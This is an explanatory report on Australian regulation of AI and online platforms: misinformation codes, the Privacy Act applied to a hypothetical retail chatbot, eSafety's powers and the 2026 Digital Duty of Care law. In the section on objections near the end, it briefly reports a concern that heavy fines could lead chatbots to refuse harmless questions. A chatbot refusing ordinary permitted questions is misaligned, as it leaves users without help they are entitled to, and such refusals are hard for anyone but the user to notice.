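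In the *Australian Greens' Dissenting Report*, Senator Hanson-Young called for European-style rules on algorithms and a digital duty of care.

Rowland listed other ways to deal with the problem, including a law on truth in political advertising and the AI regulation that the industry minister was then preparing. About a year later the government dropped its mandatory guardrails for AI as well.

### The voluntary code since then

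After the bill failed, DIGI's code was the only instrument in Australia specifically for misinformation. ACMA (2024) had already told the government that signatories' reports were inconsistent, their data was patchy, and Australians could not be confident that platforms were keeping their commitments.

ACMA's next report found that signatories were removing less misinformation in Australia, according to ALIA's *Summary 4th report to government* (2026). Some platforms pointed to improvements in moderation. Removals could also have fallen because there was less misinformation to remove, or because companies were making less effort. The published data is too limited to show which explanation is right. The eight signatories supplied 170 datasets in total, but only 37 covered three years or more, and none of those came from Google, Meta or TikTok.

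The code may also be narrowed to cover only disinformation. DIGI opened a review in September 2025, and its main question was whether to remove misinformation from the code, according to the Centre for Media Transition at UTS (2025). Removing it would ease the free-speech concern, since platforms would no longer have to police honest mistakes. But someone who believes a chatbot's false answer and shares it is making an honest mistake, so the narrower code would miss one of the main harms that DP-REG described.

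### AI in newsrooms and payment for news

DP-REG thought AI could help news organisations generate story ideas, search large datasets, catch errors and spend less time on administration, as long as they were open about using it and editors supervised the results. In a 2024 survey that ACMA cited, 59% of Australians were uncomfortable with news produced mainly by AI, compared with 45% globally.

Generative AI tools draw on news articles, and DP-REG also noted that media companies such as News Corp had called for a share of the revenue. The regulators took no position on the claim.

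Parliament passed a law on payment for news on 20 August 2026, but it deals with an older dispute. Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn must pay a levy of 2.5% of their Australian advertising revenue unless they reach commercial deals with publishers. A platform with $1 billion in Australian advertising revenue would owe $25 million, less an offset for its spending on deals, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). It would need deals with eight news businesses to avoid the levy, according to Stan's *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (2026).

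The law does not cover AI platforms (AdNews, *Last minute News Bargaining Incentive tweaks 'a meaningful improvement'*, 2026). A company that trains a chatbot on Australian journalism owes nothing under it, so publishers have to rely on copyright and private deals. The government did protect their bargaining position in October 2025 by ruling out a copyright exception for AI training.

### How the Privacy Act applies to a chatbot

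The Privacy Act applies when an organisation uses personal information to train, test or deploy an AI system. Its main rules are the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which cover personal information from collection to destruction. They bind federal agencies and, with some exceptions, businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million.

Suppose a furniture retailer with a turnover of $40 million trains a chatbot on old customer emails so that its staff can ask about orders and refunds. A customer named Priya once wrote to complain about a broken chair. The chatbot tells an employee that she has made two false refund claims. This is untrue, but the employee notes it in Priya's file and refuses her next refund.

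| Stage | Principle | What the retailer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the emails | APPs 3 and 5 | Collect only what it reasonably needs, and tell customers how it handles their information |
| Training the chatbot | APP 6 | Get consent, or have another permitted ground, if training is a new purpose |
| Keeping the emails | APP 11 | Secure them, and destroy or de-identify them when it no longer needs them |
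| Acting on the answer | APP 10 | Take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate |
| Dealing with Priya's complaint | APPs 12 and 13 | Let her see what it holds about her, and correct mistakes |

Customers sent those emails to get help, so training a chatbot on them is probably a new purpose. Without consent, the retailer would usually have to show that customers would reasonably expect this use and that it relates to the original purpose. For sensitive information, such as a customer's remark that she needs a new chair for her bad back, the two purposes must be directly related.

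The retailer could avoid much of this by removing names and other identifying details first, since the Act doesn't cover information that no longer identifies anyone. In 2025 the privacy commissioner closed inquiries into I-MED, a radiology company that had supplied patients' scans to train diagnostic AI, because she was satisfied that it had de-identified the scans well enough.

The accusation against Priya appears in none of the emails, but it is still personal information because the Act's definition includes false information. DP-REG also noted that the limits on collection apply to information that an algorithm creates. The retailer therefore collects new information about Priya when the employee adds the accusation to her file. The error alone does not prove a breach, because privacy law is less strict here than the ban on misleading conduct. The retailer only had to take reasonable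 steps, such as testing the chatbot or telling staff to check its answers against order records.

The retailer can easily correct Priya's file, but correcting the chatbot is harder. The model doesn't store the accusation as a sentence that someone can delete, so the chatbot might repeat it the next day. The retailer could block answers about Priya or retrain the model, but the APPs do not specify which of these would be enough.

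The OAIC published two AI guides in October 2024, one for organisations that use commercial AI products and one for developers who train generative models. It confirmed that false AI output about an identifiable person can be personal information, and warned developers that they can't assume they may train on data just because it is public. It also advised organisations not to enter personal information into public chatbots.

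### The case for technology-neutral law

DP-REG argued that the Privacy Act's general principles let organisations adjust to their own size and risks, and keep the law relevant as technology changes. For example, the OAIC had written guidance on modern data analytics using principles nearly a decade old. In their own response to the discussion paper, academics at the UNSW Allens Hub (2023) wrote that legal definitions of AI tend to become obsolete, which is another reason to expect gaps in technology-specific rules.

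The Clearview AI case partly supports this argument. In 2021 the OAIC found that the American company had breached the Act by copying Australians' faces from the web for its facial recognition service. The OAIC did not need a specific facial recognition law to make this finding. But in August 2024 it decided not to put further resources into pursuing the company, so flexible law did not guarantee a satisfactory result.

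DP-REG also treats detailed rules and technology-specific rules as if they were the same. A duty to report a serious data breach within 72 hours is detailed but applies to any technology, while a law that only told AI developers to be fair would be specific to AI but vague. The regulators' warning about gaps applies most strongly to rules that depend on a definition of AI, and much less strongly to precise duties in general.

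Precise duties help because people know what they mean. Priya's retailer has to guess what "reasonable steps" are, and may not find out until the OAIC investigates. A rule that a person must check any AI-generated accusation before acting on it would have made the retailer's duty clear, and might have saved Priya her refund.

Gilbert + Tobin's *One giant leap* (2026) raises a similar concern about the draft privacy bill the government published in August 2026. The bill would replace the stricter test for new uses of sensitive information with a general fairness test. The law firm questions whether this would protect health and biometric information as well as the fixed rule does, and thinks businesses may put too much legal work into simple decisions.

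DP-REG mentioned that the Privacy Act allows codes that add specific requirements to the Australian Privacy Principles. The government can therefore keep a general statute and still write detailed rules where the general ones are too vague.

### What the OAIC asked for

DP-REG left the details of privacy reform to the Privacy Act Review, whose report contained 116 proposals, and to a separate submission from the OAIC (2023), dated 18 August. The OAIC agreed that existing law should come first and wanted the government to fix any privacy gaps within the Privacy Act.

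Its main request was a duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, which it called "a new keystone for the Privacy Act". It suggested that a financial institution might breach this duty if its AI inferred facts about an applicant and used them in a decision in a way the applicant didn't expect. Using personal information to advertise the same product to different people at different prices might also be unfair, so privacy law could restrict this practice, known as surveillance pricing.

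The OAIC also supported:

- privacy impact assessments before high-risk projects, which federal agencies already had to do
- rights to an explanation, to object and to have information erased
- penalties for breaches that were neither serious nor repeated
- stronger powers to gather information, which could help with the regulators' difficulty in getting access to algorithms and code

### The 2024 amendments and the 2026 draft

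Parliament passed a first set of reforms in late 2024. According to Ford's *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, they gave the OAIC new enforcement powers, provided for a children's online privacy code and let people sue over serious invasions of privacy.

They also created a transparency duty for automated decisions, which starts on 10 December 2026. An organisation that uses a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that significantly affect people will have to disclose this in its privacy policy, along with the kinds of personal information used. Someone refused a loan will be able to find out that the bank uses software for such decisions, but the duty does not entitle them to an explanation of the refusal. The Review had also proposed a right to ask how automated decisions are made.

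On 31 August 2026 the government published the second set in draft, including the fair and reasonable duty that the OAIC had wanted. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026) lists seven factors to consider. Two would count against Priya's retailer: whether a reasonable person would expect the use, and whether the retailer could have achieved its purpose with less personal information. The retailer could have removed the names from the emails or trained the chatbot on its refund policy instead. Consent alone would not make the training lawful.

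The draft also states in a note that generating information can count as collecting it, which is how DP-REG already read the law. If a retailer's software infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, the retailer would collect health information at the latest when it used or recorded that inference. De-identification would become harder, because people could count as identifiable if the data lets an organisation single them out, even without a name.

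The new right to erasure would apply only to large digital platforms, those with at least $500 million in revenue or 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. These platforms could refuse if deletion was technically impossible or infeasible. AI developers might well rely on this exception, since removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult.

Crompton and Shao (2026) describe the draft as "technology-agnostic", so the government has kept to the approach the regulators defended in 2023. Consultation closed on 18 September, and the government planned to introduce a bill before the end of the year.

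### The small businesses that the Act leaves out

DP-REG stated the Privacy Act's $3 million turnover threshold but did not call it a gap in coverage. This omission is strange in an argument for general law, because the Act deliberately leaves out most Australian businesses. The OAIC's separate submission mentions the Review's proposal to remove the threshold only in a footnote.

The exemption spares small firms the cost of compliance, but it assumes that a small firm can do little harm with personal information, and AI makes that assumption less safe. A business with a few staff can now buy software that analyses thousands of customers' messages. If Priya's retailer had a turnover of $2 million, the APPs would probably not apply to its chatbot.

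The 2026 draft keeps the exemption, except for small businesses that trade in personal information. The AIIA (2024), which represents the technology industry, criticised the government for leaving the exemption in place in the first round of reform. Gilbert + Tobin note that the exemption is also a key barrier to the European Union recognising Australia's privacy protections as adequate.

The exemption would also affect AI suppliers. Under the draft, a supplier that handles data on a client's written instructions would not have to follow most of the APPs, and the client would be responsible for the supplier's breaches. But this would apply only if the Act covered both companies. The Review had proposed bringing small suppliers under the Act when they work for a larger client, but the government left that out as well.

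## Online safety and the call for rules before release

The Online Safety Act 2021, unlike the Privacy Act, has no turnover threshold, so eSafety can act against a two-person start-up as well as Meta. The Act's main limitation in 2023 was that eSafety could usually deal with an AI product only after Australians had started using it.

DP-REG was mainly worried about what people could make with generative AI, including realistic images of child sexual abuse and deepfake videos that put someone in a sexual scene without their consent. They could also generate large amounts of convincing text to bully or manipulate a target, or to groom children. Abusers did all of this before generative AI existed, but it took them time or skill. With a language model, one person can keep up many conversations at once.

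### What eSafety could do in 2023

eSafety ran four schemes under which people could complain about harmful content. They covered:

- illegal and restricted material, divided into class 1 (such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content) and class 2 (such as pornography)
- intimate images that someone produced or shared without consent
- cyberbullying of a child
- cyber abuse of an adult

The legal definitions depend on the content and its effect, so all four schemes apply to AI-generated material that meets them. eSafety could help a victim get the material removed, advise them on avoiding further harm, and take offenders to court. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered a man to pay $343,500 for posting deepfake sexual images of women, in a case eSafety had started in 2023. The penalty for his posts did not affect the software that makes such images.

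Two other schemes dealt with how companies run their services. Under the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government standards, eSafety could issue notices requiring social media, messaging and other services to report on how they were keeping users safe. It had issued 13 by July 2023. Each included questions about the company's use of AI to detect illegal and harmful content. The regulators noted that eSafety could in future ask providers about the safety of their own generative AI.

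Companies had to answer the notices, but they didn't have to meet the expectations. If a company fell short of the expectations, eSafety could publish a statement saying so. In October 2023, eSafety fined X $610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X could have avoided that fine by answering fully and honestly, even if its answers showed that its safety measures were poor.

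The industry codes were stricter. Industry associations drafted them, and eSafety could register a draft, or write a binding standard if the draft didn't provide adequate safeguards. In June 2023 it registered five codes on illegal and seriously harmful material, which would take effect that December. It rejected the drafts for two broad categories, "relevant electronic services" (such as messaging and online games) and "designated internet services" (most websites and many apps), and decided to write standards for both. It planned to consider AI-generated material, including deepfake child abuse, in those standards.

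The search engine code was still undecided. Search companies had announced plans to add generative AI to their products while it was being settled, so eSafety asked the industry to redraft it to cover the new features. This is fairly good evidence for co-regulation, which Reset Tech Australia had called ineffective, though it worked because eSafety could take over the drafting if the industry's version was too weak.

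### The gap that eSafety described

eSafety also had a programme called Safety by Design, which encourages companies to anticipate harm while they are developing a product. For generative AI, its suggestions included removing illegal material from training data, adding watermarks, preventing users from generating harmful content, and publishing "model cards" that describe how a model works and where it fails.

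Companies could ignore all of this advice. The regulators wrote that eSafety had "somewhat limited ability" to make companies reduce risks during development, when companies make many of the important safety decisions. eSafety's powers generally applied only once a product was available to Australians. The regulators therefore asked the government to consider ex ante oversight, so that effective guardrails would be in place before release.

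This formally fits with "existing law first", because Parliament could add a duty to the Online Safety Act, which the government already planned to review, without creating a separate AI regime. But the regulators were asking for a kind of rule that the Act did not then contain. It would give a regulator some say over a product before it had harmed anyone, a bigger change than extending a removal scheme to a new type of image.

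Such a rule would also be hard to keep within online safety. A developer's choice of training data can affect privacy and the accuracy of a chatbot's answers as well as the risk of abuse, so the OAIC and the ACCC might each want to check the same model before release. That is an argument for the kind of common AI framework that the regulators had put last, but they did not address it. They also did not specify whether they meant a licence, a compulsory test or just a written risk assessment.

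### Codes, standards and enforcement since 2023

eSafety extended its existing rules to AI fairly quickly. It registered the redrafted search code in September 2023, and since March 2024 search engines have had to reduce the risk that their AI features will return or generate material such as child sexual abuse. The two standards took effect in December 2024. They cover AI services with a high risk of producing such material, as well as platforms that distribute AI models. A later set of codes, most of which took effect in March 2026, requires providers of AI companion chatbots to protect children from sexual conversations and from content that encourages self-harm.

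In September 2025 eSafety issued a formal warning under the standards to a British-based company whose websites people had used to make fake nude images of Australian schoolchildren. The company blocked Australian users that November. In October 2025 eSafety sent reporting notices to four providers of companion chatbots, including the company behind Character.AI.

Online safety offers the best evidence of the submission's five areas for relying on existing law. Within 18 months, eSafety had binding rules for some of the riskiest AI services without Parliament having to pass a new law. But in the fake nudes case, eSafety acted after people had already used the websites to make images of children, and the company could still offer its services elsewhere.

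### From the review to the Digital Duty of Care

Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the ACCC, led the review of the Online Safety Act, and the government published her report in February 2025. She found that the law had not kept pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). According to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, one of her key recommendations was a duty on online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

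The government formally responded to the review in April 2026. Digital Rights Watch welcomed the proposed duty in its *Response to the Online Safety Act Review* (2026) because the duty would, in principle, move the burden of online safety from individuals to companies. Ministers published a draft on 8 September and introduced a bill in October. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 October, and a Senate committee reported on 20 November. Lacking a Senate majority and facing Coalition opposition, the government made a deal with the Greens. Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House (McGuirk, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026).

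The Digital Duty of Care applies to social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, among other services. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), also listed search engines, app stores and hosting services. It had a separate category for services that let people generate material with AI and share it on other services. The draft covered harmful material whether or not it came from a user. This matters for chatbots because a chatbot can encourage someone to harm themselves without another person posting anything.

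Providers must protect everyone in Australia from "seriously harmful" material and conduct, such as child sexual abuse, encouragement of suicide and support for terrorism. They must also protect children from a wider range, including pornography and bullying.

In the House, the government accepted an amendment on chatbots from Kate Chaney, an independent MP. It covers material or conduct that imitates emotional closeness and also leads a child to depend on it "in place of human relationships", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026). A maths tutor that greets a child warmly would probably fall outside it, while a companion chatbot that tells a lonely child it loves them and that their friends don't understand them would probably be covered. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes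 that the amendment does not stop children from using chatbots.

### Whether the duty applies before release

The new law does only part of what eSafety wanted. In the September draft, the duty applied to whoever provides a service or controls it from day to day, so it began when the service began. Providers had to assess their risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could introduce new risks. The draft did not specify an assessment before a service first launched and did not require eSafety to approve anything.

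Under the draft, a large social network that wanted to add an AI image generator would have to assess the risks first, but a start-up could launch the same generator as a new app in March and, on a literal reading, finish its first assessment the following February. Waiting that long would be unwise, because the general duty would already apply on launch day and the draft took account of what a provider ought reasonably to have known. But eSafety would find out about a poor assessment only by asking for it, and the company would then have 30 days to hand it over.

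Parliament amended the bill before passing it, and the amendments may have added a step before launch. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) describes the final law's risk assessments as annual. If the rest of the draft's wording survived, a company must act before it releases a risky new feature on an existing service, but for an entirely new product it mostly just has a strong incentive to do so.

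The communications minister, Anika Wells, has described the law more ambitiously. In an interview published by the Australian Government, she said technology companies should meet the same basic safety standards as makers of cars, food and toys, and that the duty would make them "do safety-by-design". The comparison with cars overstates what the law requires, since a carmaker needs approval before selling a new model in Australia.

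### Penalties, lawsuits and the start date

A company that breaches the duty faces a fine of $109 million or up to 5% of its global revenue, according to *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026). The percentage is the larger figure when global revenue exceeds about $2.2 billion. The government's original bill had only the flat amount, and the Greens negotiated the increase. The penalty is much heavier than under the Basic Online Safety Expectations, where the worst result of poor safety measures was a critical statement.

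The Greens also won a right for individuals and groups to sue platforms that breach the duty, and an external complaints body that should be faster than a court. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes a university media release in which Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, said the original framework focused on preventing harm and gave people no dedicated way to seek compensation afterwards. She also thought regulators' fines might not always be enough to change the behaviour of the largest companies.

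The duty takes effect in about a year, so eSafety will rely on its older powers until late 2027. The duty will then replace the industry codes, the standards and the Basic Online Safety Expectations, according to Mallesons (2026), but eSafety will keep the complaints schemes. This may leave AI companies with less precise instructions than they have now, because the codes and standards set out specific steps for particular services. Under the draft, eSafety could restore some of that detail by publishing guidelines on the duty and setting requirements for risk assessments.

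### An app that makes fake nudes

An invented example shows how much the changes matter. A small overseas company launches an app that turns ordinary photos into fake nudes. Hannah, a nurse in Brisbane, finds that a former colleague has used it on one of her holiday photos and posted the result online.

| Stage | What eSafety could do in July 2023 | What changes under the new law, based on the September draft |
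|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Encourage the company to follow Safety by Design | Very little, because a new app needs no approval |
| After launch, before any complaint | Ask the company to report on its safety measures, and publish a statement if they fell short | eSafety can order app stores and search engines to drop the app, and can seek a penalty for breach of the duty |
| After Hannah complains | Have the image removed | eSafety can also order search engines to stop linking to the image, and Hannah can sue the company |

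In 2023 eSafety could have helped Hannah with her image, but the app would have stayed available to everyone else. The standards have improved this since December 2024, and eSafety could now warn the company as it warned the British-based one. But a small company with no staff or assets in Australia might ignore the warning, and Hannah might never collect any damages she won.

For this reason, the most useful new power may be the one over app stores and search engines, which are mostly run by companies that can't easily ignore Australian law. Under the draft, these companies would have 24 hours to comply. The maximum penalty for not complying was about $11 million for a company, a tenth of the penalty for breaching the duty. eSafety could act without waiting for a complaint. The power was due to start the day after royal assent, a year earlier than the duty.

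The draft power to order app stores to remove an app applied only if its makers designed it mainly to generate fake nudes or people mainly used it for that. Someone could make the same picture of Hannah with a general image generator that most people use for birthday cards and logos. eSafety couldn't use this power to have that generator removed. It would have to show instead that the provider had breached its duty of care.

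### Objections to the duty

Sarah Henderson, the Coalition's communications spokesperson, exaggerated when she said that the law was based on "undefined concepts of harm". The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026) explains that the bill contains long lists of harmful material, including deepfake nudes. But the list for children ends with a general category for anything else that may cause them serious harm. The standard of conduct is also rather vague. The September draft required providers to do what was "reasonably practicable" and listed factors to weigh, much as Australian workplace safety law does for employers. The later version quoted by Information Age requires them to "take appropriate action", and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined whether this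 was clear enough.

The committee also considered the cost to businesses. Wells replied that low-risk services, such as the website of a café or a bookkeeper, would not be covered. The draft allowed other providers to consider the cost of a safety measure, including whether that cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. This should help a small AI developer that can't afford a large moderation team, though it would still have to pay someone to work out which measures it could reasonably leave out.

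The draft treated privacy in the same way, and did not require companies to act on lawful private communications between consenting adults. Protecting children is harder to reconcile with privacy. A chatbot provider that has to treat a 15-year-old differently from an adult needs some idea of its users' ages, and the more reliable ways of checking tend to involve collecting more information about everyone. The government promised stronger privacy protections in the final law, but they can't remove this conflict entirely.

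Free speech was the most contested issue, as it had been with the misinformation bill. In *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia objected that the September draft threatened lawful speech and gave too much power to the communications minister, who could have added new kinds of harm to the lists. The government removed that power before introducing the bill. It also exempted material such as journalism, entertainment, academic research and public health information. Despite these substantial concessions, the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" when it passed.

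The exemptions make it hard to accept that charge as a description of the text. The Coalition's older argument that fines could make companies over-cautious is more plausible, and Mallesons also raised a possible chilling effect. Chatbots might refuse to answer harmless questions, and this could be especially hard to notice because only the user would see the refusal.

Removing the minister's power also has a drawback, because Parliament will have to amend the law before the duty covers any new kind of serious harm to adults that AI creates. Some critics thought the duty was already too narrow. Academics at UTS (2026) argued that the draft was unlikely to reach risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights, which are central to the European Union's Digital Services Act.

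Taylor has promised to repeal the law if the Coalition wins the 2028 election. The duty doesn't start until late 2027, so eSafety may have only a few months of experience with it before the election.
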